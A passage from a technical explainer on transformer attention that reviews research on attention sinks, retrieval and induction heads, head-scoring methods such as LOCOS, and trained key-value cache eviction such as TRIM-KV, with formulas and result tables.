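where $D$ is the number of coordinates. Suppose $D=4096$, one coordinate is 1,000 and all the others are about 1. The vector's length is about 1,002, so normalisation reduces the large coordinate to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. In an ordinary vector whose coordinates are all about 1, they would stay at about 1. Normalisation thus erases most of what distinguishes one first token from another and leaves nearly the same vector in every text.

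The first token's key is a fixed matrix times this vector, so it is also nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that such keys typically vary in only one or two dimensions. In some heads, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token becomes a sink. In other heads they do not, and attention depends on the content of the text.

Two other studies support parts of this account. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in models from several families, extreme activations emerge in a single layer and sinks appear in the next layer. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, identified a few neurons in Llama-2 that enlarge the first token's vector. Setting these neurons' output to zero removed most of the enlargement.

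Yona and colleagues also explain why sinks can form elsewhere. The first attention layer separates the first token from later ones, but it fails when one token repeats many times. A weighted average of identical values is the same as a single value, so a position late in a long run of "the" looks much like a text containing "the" only once. The neurons that amplify the first token then amplify the repeated tokens, which become sinks too. According to Sun and colleagues, full stops and line breaks can also become sinks this way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

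Attention sinks form differently in some models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines a 2019 OpenAI model that adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector and a fixed bias to every query. In the layers studied, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first position's position vector with that of the second left only 3% of this attention, while erasing the first token's own vector left 99.7%. Removing the query biases left 45%, so the sink depends partly on a match between these biases and the first position's key. Many other architectures form sinks without query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal mechanism, and that a method for removing sinks from one kind of model may not work on another.

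### Whether extreme activations cause sinks

In standard models, extreme activations and sinks usually occur at the same tokens, and the activations come first. This makes it natural to assume that the activations are the cause. Sun and colleagues tested the assumption by training models of 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one part of the design or training at a time. These are some of their results:

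| Model | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No training on predictions at the first 1,024 positions | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Separate output gates for each head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
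| One output gate shared by all heads | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |

The second and third rows show that sinks don't require extreme activations. The model with the squashing function still used the first token as a sink, even though its largest activation was 25 times smaller than the standard model's. The fourth row shows that extreme activations aren't sufficient either, since its activations are ten times larger than usual but sinks are much rarer. Extreme activations are best understood as the way standard models build a constant key, and models whose design rules them out learn to build one by other means.

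### What happens when heads can switch themselves off

The last two rows of the table follow up an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the output of each attention head. If $x_t$ is the normalised residual stream at the newest position, the gated output is

$$o^{\text{gated}}_t=o_t\odot\sigma(W_g x_t)$$

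where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A gate close to 0 makes the head's output negligible, wherever its attention went.

The 15-billion-parameter baseline model gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over all layers. With the gate, this fell to 4.8%. In one layer with a particularly strong sink, it fell from 83% to 4%. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76.

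Qiu and colleagues then varied the gate to see which of its properties mattered. A simpler gate with one value per head worked almost as well, leaving 7.3% of attention on the first token. That share was 30.1% when all heads used the same gate values, 36.4% when the gate did not depend on the current token, and 45.1% when it could not fall below 0.5. The sink therefore largely disappears only when each head can switch itself off separately, depending on the current token. A sink provides this ability in an ungated model, so these results are the best evidence that sinks mainly serve to let heads switch off.

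Attention sinks can also persist when extreme activations shrink. When Qiu and colleagues put the gate on the value vectors instead of the head's output, the average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but 29.7% of attention still went to the first token. A gate on the values depends on the tokens a head attends to, so it cannot turn off the head's output for one particular query.

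### A brake on mixing

Each attention layer blends information from many positions. In a deep model with a long context, repeated blending could make the vectors at different positions so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. They argue that idle heads are useful because sinks prevent over-mixing by keeping many heads from contributing to the blending.

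To test the over-mixing explanation, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, as over-mixing predicts, but the comparison is weak because removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models trained with a marker always in first place, they found that removing it nearly eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

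They also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer contexts would form more sinks. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. To test the second, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common at longer lengths.

Sun and colleagues' results on context length are hard to reconcile with this. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens only increased the share of heads with a sink from 42% to 46%. When they excluded predictions at the first 1,024 positions from training, the share fell to 13%, and when they excluded the first 2,048, it fell to 1.2%. If long contexts made sinks necessary, these models should have had more of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head that puts its surplus weight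 on the first token can ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words.

The models differed in size and training data, and Sun and colleagues never trained on contexts as short as 128 tokens, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The two explanations also overlap, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. But a long context alone is not enough to produce sinks.

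### Sinks that carry a signal

Fesser and colleagues argue that not every sink means an idle head. They distinguish sinks with a near-zero value vector, which suppress a head's output, from "broadcast" sinks, whose value vector is as long as an ordinary token's. The two kinds look identical on an attention map, but a broadcast sink adds nearly the same update to every position that attends to it.

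Researchers found both suppressing sinks and broadcast sinks in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, and tested what each kind does by changing its value vectors. Setting a suppressing sink's value to zero had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero substantially changed the model's final vectors. Replacing it with a broadcast sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect, which suggests that most of what these sinks broadcast is the same across images.

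Gating replaces the function of suppressing sinks but not that of broadcast sinks. In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced suppressing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

These results may not carry over to language models. Image models let every position attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole image. The first token of a text attends only to itself, so its cached entries contain nothing about what comes later. It can give later tokens a constant, or perhaps some information about which token it is, but not a summary of the text. A sink on a later full stop can summarize the text before it, because that position can attend to all of that text.

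A sink's contribution can be useful even if it is constant, and some evidence suggests that it counteracts the contributions of other tokens. Shi and colleagues, who also treat sinks as functional, weakened them without removing them by masking some coordinates of the vector that the extreme activations had made constant. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, this raised the average score on five benchmarks by about half a point. The gain is small, but it suggests that sinks in standard models are somewhat stronger than they need to be.

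### Newer architectures and million-token contexts

Qiu and colleagues found that a sink taking half of a model's attention did little harm within the context lengths the model was trained for. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5. When the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding, without further training, the scores fell to 58.8 and 31.7. They suggest that ungated models rely on a sink that doesn't adapt well to the new encoding, though they offer no rigorous explanation.

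Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens and uses gated attention in its full-context layers. It is not known whether these layers still have an attention sink at that length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a test that a model passes if less than 5% of its attention goes to the first token, but has no measurements of Kimi K3. Its results come from models of about a million parameters on texts of 96 to 768 tokens.

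In these tiny models, adding a gate reduced first-token attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%. This is weak evidence about the effect of gating, because first-token attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the same ungated model. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

As the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the first token's share of attention in the ungated model fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but it rose from 30 to 97 times what the token would get if attention were spread evenly. The drop in raw share therefore doesn't show that the sink is fading, and raw percentages from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

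### How to read the column

Where the first column of an attention map is dark, many heads are mostly inactive. This does not show that the model relies on the first word, since almost any other word in that position would attract the same attention. Gaps in the column are often more informative. When a head that usually attends to the first token attends elsewhere, as Gemma's apostrophe head does, what it responds to is probably present.

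Heads can be inactive even when the attention map has no dark column. In gpt-oss, the surplus weight goes to the extra term in the softmax, so a row of the map sums to less than 1 and the missing part is the sink. In a gated model, a head may appear to attend strongly to a name while its gate blocks nearly all of the output. The map should therefore multiply each weight by the gate, or at least show the gate's value next to it.

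Because the sink makes everything else on the map look faint, people often drop the first column and rescale the rest of each row to sum to 1:

$$\tilde a_{t,i}=\frac{a_{t,i}}{1-a_{t,1}}\qquad (i>1)$$

Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can be misleading, because it makes idle heads look as active as working ones. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the first token and 0.02 to a comma, while another gives 0.10 to the first token and 0.90 to a password. After rescaling, the comma and the password each have a weight of 1 in their own head, so they look equally important in an average over the two heads. Without rescaling, the averages are 0.01 for the comma and 0.45 for the password.

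When plotting an attention map, it is safer to leave the first token's column out of the colour scale, keep the other weights as they are, and plot the first token's share separately. Rescaling the other weights is useful only for showing how a head divides the attention that doesn't go to the sink, and only in rows where a substantial share is left. Other sinks need the same treatment, but a dark column at a full stop could instead mean that the token holds a summary of the preceding sentence. The length of the token's value vector is a quick first check. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, sinks that suppress a head's output had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. A longer vector means that the token contributes something, though that contribution may still be constant.

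The sliding-window experiment showed that removing the first token from the cache does harm, although its column can safely be left out of a plot. Eviction methods therefore often have a fixed rule to keep the first few tokens, and some trained scoring components learn to keep them without such a rule.

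## Attention heads that fetch information from far back

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token or to nearby text. When an answer depends on a fact 50,000 tokens earlier, a small group of other heads has to retrieve that fact. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named these retrieval heads and proposed a test for finding them. Other researchers have since used different tests, and the resulting lists of heads overlap surprisingly little.

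### Counting copied tokens

The test hides a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token appears in the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token there. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ gets credit for, the head's retrieval score is

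$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Credit depends only on which token gets the largest attention weight, so a head that gives the right token a weight of 0.4 and the first token 0.5 gets no credit, even though it may pass on a lot of information.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. They report that under 5% of heads qualified, although their detailed counts range from 3 to 6% depending on the model. Between 45 and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every text, while weaker ones responded only to some texts or to parts of the needle. Fine-tuned models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

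Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought the needle score below 50 out of 100 in every model tested. Disabling random heads lowered it much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads disabled, a model might recall part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more disabled, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as recommending the Golden Gate Bridge, while the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token. If an attention map shows a retrieval head attending mostly to that token, the attention sink, while the model states a fact supposedly from the document, the fact may be false.

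Outside needle tests, masking the same heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to look back at the problem, but had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the experiment with a simpler test. A head passes if its largest attention weight at the answer position falls anywhere in the needle. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4 to 9% of heads passed. Masking 87 of them reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

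The choice of test strongly affected which heads qualified. Bayram also scored heads by how much the answer's tokens attended to the needle. Of the heads that at least one test selected, both tests selected 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. The evidence is strong that a small group of heads does much of the retrieval, but much weaker for any particular list of those heads.

### Induction heads

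Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, which researchers discovered earlier. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and "Marta" appears again a page later. An induction head at the second "Marta" attends to the earlier "Kowalski" and raises its probability as the next token.

One head can't do this alone, because nothing in the token "Kowalski" shows which word came before it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token to the position after it. The entry for "Kowalski" then contains information about "Marta", and the induction head can match the second "Marta" against it.

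Researchers find induction heads by showing a model a random sequence twice. Because the sequence is random, the model can predict the second copy well only by copying from the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines a head's induction score as its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

A short list of high-scoring heads can miss others that do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small with their averages. Replacing the five known induction heads' outputs removed 60.8% of the model's gain from copying. A wider group of 30 heads removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Replacing the additional heads' outputs one head at a time had almost no effect, so these heads probably serve as backups.

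An induction head matches a repeated token, while a retrieval head is any head that attends to a known answer, regardless of the mechanism. Bayram notes that the two groups need not contain the same heads, but they overlapped considerably in later experiments.

### Attention from the question to the evidence

Copying is a narrow definition of retrieval. A head may help the model find a relevant passage that it then paraphrases or reasons about. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by the attention that a question's tokens give to the evidence. If $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $E$ the set of positions in the evidence, head $h$ gets

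$$\text{QR}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{i\in E}a^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

averaged over a set of examples. The examples need labels for the relevant passages but no written answers, and 70 realistic questions about chat histories were enough.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads under this score were also in the top 32 under the original score. Masking the new set made the model fail nearly every needle test, while masking the original set hurt its performance much less, even though needle tests were used to choose the original heads.

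*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar heads to build a small memory for long documents. The model computed keys for the document before seeing any question, then read each question without the document. The attention of 16 heads determined which 2,048 tokens the model reread. With documents of 128,000 tokens, the tokens selected using Llama-3.1-8B contained the answer for 80.9% of development questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search method.

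They also tested whether the model relies on these heads in ordinary use, with its full cache and texts of 32,000 tokens:

| Heads masked in Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5 |
| 16 detected heads | 54.4 |
| 16 random heads from the same layers (median of 23 sets) | 79.3 |
| 64 detected heads | 7.1 |
| 64 random heads from the same layers (median of 10 sets) | 48.2 |

The 16 detected heads clearly matter more than others, but the model kept about two thirds of its score without them. The rows for 64 heads are harder to interpret, because removing that many heads at random also does serious damage. A large drop after masking many heads is good evidence about those heads only if masking a matched random set does much less harm.

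In Llama, these heads also behaved like induction heads. Their average induction score was 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads, and they attended to the tokens in the document just after words from the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the detected heads attended to the matching words themselves.

Looking up words works poorly when the evidence forms a chain. In one task, a text assigns a value to a variable, then passes it to a second variable, and so on through five statements. The question contains the value, so the heads found the first statement, but they never selected all five. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements to the selection, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

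This failure arose partly because the model read the question by itself. When it read the question after the document, as it normally would, attention from the end of the prompt selected tokens containing 82.5% of the answers in this task, up from 51.2%. Which heads look useful therefore depends on both the scoring formula and how the test presents the question.

### Different heads at successive steps

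All of these scores average over many examples and produce one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, February 2026) applied the original copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads passed at least once.

The active set also changed quickly. On average, the heads active at both of two consecutive steps made up 28% of those active at either. If 13 heads are active at each step, about 6 stay active from one step to the next. The all-or-nothing test probably exaggerates the turnover somewhat. A head whose weight on the right token falls from 0.41 to 0.39 drops out if another token now gets 0.40.

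To see whether these changes matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find its active heads, masked them, and ran the step again. This harmed needle retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favours the step's own heads, because they were about to copy the right token while some heads on the fixed list were inactive. It still shows that the fixed list leaves out heads the model needs. As the researchers masked more of a step's own heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 strongest heads on the fixed list became active to compensate, but accuracy still fell to zero once 20 were masked.

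The model's internal state largely predicts which heads are active at each step. A small network given only the model's final internal vector at a step identified 84% of the active heads, and 83% of the heads it selected were active. A fixed list of heads is a reasonable starting point for mapping a whole answer, but explaining a particular word requires checking which heads were active when the model wrote it.

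### Scoring what a head writes

A head can attend strongly to the right passage and still contribute nothing to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, July 2026) introduced a score called LOCOS that measures what each head adds to the residual stream.

In one example of the problem, two heads both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki", a person connected with the tower in the text. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but its output is unrelated to "Yuki". Head B gives it a weight of 0.08, but its output makes the model more likely to write "Yuki". On an attention map, head A looks almost four times as important. Neither head gets credit under the original retrieval score, because the token they attend to is not the one the model writes.

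This second problem is severe in NoLiMa, a test whose questions share almost no words with the needle. The strongest head's original retrieval score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

LOCOS uses the fact that a model stores an output vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a final normalisation, the dot product of $u_y$ with the last residual stream gives the token's logit, its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The direct contribution of position $i$ to the answer's logit through one head is then approximately

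$$\phi_{t,i}=a_{t,i}\;u_y\cdot(W_O v_i)$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output projection. For head A, $\phi$ is about zero because its output is perpendicular to $u_y$. For head B, it is 1.3.

Some heads raise the answer's logit wherever they attend, for instance because the answer is a common word. To cancel this effect, LOCOS compares the needle $N$ with an equally long stretch of average text:

$$C_t=\sum_{i\in N}\phi_{t,i}-\frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{i\notin N}\phi_{t,i}$$

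Here $n$ is the number of positions in the context. For example, if a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, the contrast is about 4.5. A head's final score is the average contrast over all steps at which the model wrote a correct answer token.

### What happened when LOCOS heads were removed

To test the scores, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top heads with a constant average vector, so that the heads no longer chose positions by content. They then measured ROUGE-L, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shares with the correct one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new NoLiMa questions, with 50 heads removed:

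| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention contrast, ignoring what heads write | 0.148 |
| Original retrieval score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Original retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing 50 LOCOS heads lowered ROUGE-L to nearly zero in five of the six models tested and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

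The control in the third row makes the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text as LOCOS, but uses attention weights in place of $\phi$. It achieves about half of LOCOS's improvement over the original score in Qwen3-8B, so dropping the requirement that a head attend to the exact word the model is writing mattered about as much as measuring the head's output.

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing. To control for this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative contrast, whose support for the answer comes mainly from text outside the needle. Performance hardly changed. This control is imperfect, since a head can also have a negative contrast because it lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle. But without its top LOCOS heads, the model still answered general-knowledge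 and arithmetic questions about as well as before, so removing them did not simply break the model.

On two harder tests that require combining facts, removing the 50 heads chosen by LOCOS lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. LOCOS's advantage was less consistent in other models. Across six models and both tests, removing the heads it chose lowered accuracy the most in 6 of 12 cases. On one of the tests, removing heads chosen by the original score lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

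Gemma-3-27B is the clearest case in which attention alone did better. Removing 20 heads chosen by the attention contrast lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while removing 20 chosen by LOCOS lowered it only to 0.369. LOCOS may have done worse because it measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it misses heads whose output a later feed-forward network turns into the answer. Gema and colleagues tried a learned correction for the later layers. It closed much of the gap when many heads were removed but made the choice of the first few heads worse, so they could not fully explain the result.

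A high LOCOS score also doesn't mean a head matters by itself. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B without the needle, restored one head's activity at a time from a run with the needle, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Only 2 of the 10 heads that produced the most recovery were among LOCOS's top 10, compared with 3 in Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS is better at finding a group of heads that the model needs together than at ranking the heads within that group.

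In models that process images, the heads that attend most to a target image also tend to differ from those that write the most recoverable information about it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks heads by each measure and finds that the two top-100 lists share only 35 to 47 heads. It also recommends removing a head's output instead of altering its query, because a head with an altered query still writes something. By this standard, Gema and colleagues' removal test was fairly mild.

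### Strengthening retrieval

If retrieval heads find the right evidence, their attention could help the rest of the model use it. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its question-focused retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% at most steps, but their attention to it fell sharply, leaving too weak a signal for the model.

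DySCO strengthens this signal at every step. It averages the attention of the retrieval heads, selects the tokens with the most attention, and adds $\ln\beta$ to the scores of those tokens in every head of the model. If $m_i$ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for others, the new weights are

$$\tilde a_{t,i}=\frac{\beta^{m_i}e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j\beta^{m_j}e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

With $\beta=4$, for example, a single selected token with a weight of 0.10 would rise to 0.31.

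With 16,000 tokens of context, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task from 19% to 33%. Selecting tokens with random heads gave 20%, and never updating the initial selection gave 23%, so both the choice of heads and the updating mattered. On LongBench-V2, the score rose from 43.4 to 51.2, but random heads reached 47.0, so almost half of that gain did not depend on finding the right heads. At 32,000 tokens, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task only from 1% to 2%.

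Training can also strengthen retrieval. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) generated answers from a normal model and from a copy with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the normal answers. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. Using a copy with random heads masked instead raised it to 47.0. For Qwen3-8B, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to Llama concentrating retrieval in fewer heads.

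### Which heads to show on a map

When only a few heads retrieve a fact, averaging over all heads can hide it, as in the earlier example of the password and the line break. The problem gets worse as the text grows, because irrelevant tokens take up more of the total. When Ma and colleagues used attention from all heads to select 2,048 tokens, the selection included 85% of the answers at 32,000 tokens but only 36% at 128,000. With 16 chosen heads, it included 91% and 81%. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages using 32 question-focused heads in Llama-3.1-70B, and 88.3% of the relevant passages were in the top ten, compared with 58.2% for an earlier method that used all heads.

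It is better to choose heads for the particular model, using questions that resemble the task of interest and whose evidence is known. The copying score may be enough for a model that quotes a contract, but answers that involve paraphrase or inference also require question-focused scores and LOCOS.

These two methods can identify heads in different parts of the same model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Ye and colleagues place the question-focused heads in layers 17 to 20, while the groups of heads with the highest LOCOS scores are in layers 29 to 34. This may be because the middle layers locate the evidence and later layers turn it into an answer. LOCOS also favours late layers because it focuses on direct effects, although the test that restored one head at a time found its most important heads in the upper layers too. Mapping only one group could miss either how the model found the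 passage or how it used it.

Raw attention weights tend to fall as a text grows, so an attention map should also show each token's rank within a head. The rank helps distinguish a head that doesn't pick out the evidence from one that ranks it highly but gives it too little weight.

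## Scores trained to decide which tokens to keep or select

Rules based on past attention, such as H2O and SnapKV, give low scores to tokens that have received little attention so far, even if the final answer will depend on them. Some researchers therefore train small networks to predict which tokens a model will need. One design scores each token once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Another keeps every token and selects a few thousand for each new query.

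### One number per token

At the ICLR conference in 2026, Bui and colleagues presented TRIM-KV, which adds a small network called a retention gate to every layer of an existing model. When the model processes token $i$, the gate takes the vector at that position and outputs a retention score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 for each key-value head in the layer. This score never changes, but the token's standing in the cache shrinks with age. At step $t$ it is

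$$\beta_i^{\,t-i}$$

A new token enters the cache with a standing of 1. If the cache then exceeds its budget, the system evicts the token with the lowest standing. Each key-value head does this separately.

For example, a token with $\beta=0.999$ has a standing of 0.368 at age 1,000. A token with $\beta=0.9$ has a standing of 0.349 at age 10, so the much older token outlasts it. One step earlier, the newer token still ranked higher, with a standing of 0.387.

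Small differences in $\beta$ near 1 greatly change how long a token keeps its standing. A token with $\beta=0.9$ loses half its standing in about 7 steps, one with $\beta=0.999$ in 693, and one with $\beta=0.9999$ in about 6,900. The last two scores would look identical on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a map should plot standing or half-life instead of $\beta$.

The gate doesn't need attention weights, so it works with fast attention kernels. With 32,000 tokens of context and a budget of 1,024, Bui and colleagues measured 130 tokens per second with the gate, compared with 125 for SnapKV and 68 for the full cache.

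### Training the gates

Eviction is all or nothing, so a slight change in $\beta$ usually has no effect on the output, and training would have nothing to go on. During training, Bui and colleagues therefore let tokens fade gradually. They replace the zeros and ones in the eviction formula with each token's standing:

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\beta_i^{\,t-i}\,e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\beta_j^{\,t-j}\,e^{s_{t,j}}}\,v_i$$

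This is the same as adding $(t-i)\ln\beta_i$ to the token's attention score. With $\beta_i=0.999$, the score falls by about 1 every 1,000 steps.

The researchers freeze the model and train only the gates. One part of the training loss compares the next-token probabilities of the gated model with those of the original, and also rewards correct predictions of the training text. The other part penalises each head for keeping too much:

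$$L_{\text{cap}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i^{\,t-i}-M\Big)$$

The inner sum is a soft count of the tokens in the cache. If every token had the same $\beta$, this count would level off at $1/(1-\beta)$. The limit of $M=256$ that Bui and colleagues used for mathematics would then allow a $\beta$ of about 0.996, or a half-life of 177 tokens. To keep some tokens longer than this and stay within the limit, a gate must let others fade faster.

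The penalty is essential to TRIM-KV's accuracy. With Qwen3-4B and a budget of 4,096 tokens, TRIM-KV scored 75.8% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the mathematics competition, but 42.9% without the penalty. Removing either the comparison with the original model or the reward for correct predictions lowered the score by only three to four points.

During inference, the gates don't change the attention weights, so a token with a score of 0.37 is not used at 37% strength. The scores only determine the order in which the system evicts tokens, and each token counts in full until then.

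### What different heads keep

Bui and colleagues draw one kind of map showing each token's score and another showing whether the token is still in the cache. All of their maps show Qwen3-4B solving a single AIME24 problem.

Averaged over all layers and heads, the highest retention scores went to the marker that opens the text and to words from the problem such as "shop", "walk" and "minutes". Whitespace and punctuation got the lowest. Individual heads look very different:

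| Head | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 0 | Recent tokens, in several windows of different widths |
| Layer 1, head 1 | Recent tokens, in a single window |
| Layer 4, head 5 | Pronouns, prepositions and words like "wait" and "let" |
| Layer 9, head 7 | The problem statement |
| Layer 15, head 2 | Certain tokens of any age, with no window |
| Layer 27, head 2 | Mostly full stops |
| Layer 32, head 2 | Numbers and operators |

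The windows follow from the decay formula. If a gate gives all tokens nearly the same $\beta$, the oldest token always has the lowest standing, so the head keeps only the most recent ones. Several windows appear if the tokens fall into groups with different $\beta$ values. If a head evicts tokens once their standing drops to 0.37, tokens with $\beta=0.99$ last 99 steps and tokens with $\beta=0.999$ last 994. The result is a dense, narrow band along the diagonal and a sparser band about ten times as wide.

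Windows are more common in early layers. In later layers, more heads keep the attention sink at the first token throughout.

Some heads also show small triangles that fade when a sentence ends or the subject changes. Bui and colleagues call this context switching, but the gate scored those tokens before the sentence ended, so the ending could not have affected their scores. Either the gate had already predicted that they should be kept only briefly, or later tokens that ranked higher replaced them.

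For the head that keeps full stops, Bui and colleagues hypothesise that each full stop summarises the sentence before it. This is plausible because entries at full stops carry such information in some models. However, the map shows only that the gate ranked these entries highly. Averaging over heads hides this pattern, because punctuation has some of the lowest average scores.

### Where the method works and where it fails

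Bui and colleagues tested TRIM-KV on SCBench, a set of tasks with contexts of around 128,000 tokens, with a budget of 4,096 tokens per head. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Task | Full cache | TRIM-KV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop retrieval | 49.6 | 49.2 | 0.3 |
| Summarising | 36.5 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 20.5 | 23.6 | 10.0 |
| Open questions | 28.8 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
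| Finding numbers | 32.6 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Finding code | 53.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Key-value lookup | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On multi-hop retrieval, which requires combining facts from several places in the text, TRIM-KV did almost as well as the full cache, presumably because those facts look different from the filler around them. Key-value lookup requires retrieving one entry from a long list of arbitrary pairs. The cache is too small to hold them all, and a better gate wouldn't help, because nothing before the question indicates which pair will be needed.

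TRIM-KV's most striking reported result, that it beat the full cache on AIME24, is now in doubt. Bui and colleagues reported 75.8% with 4,096 tokens kept and 65.5% with all tokens kept. In the acknowledgments of a follow-up paper, *Make Each Token Count*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a bug in how they had aggregated the full-cache results for this model on this test. The 65.5% figure also looks too low because a method that only approximates full attention reached 71.0% in their own comparison.

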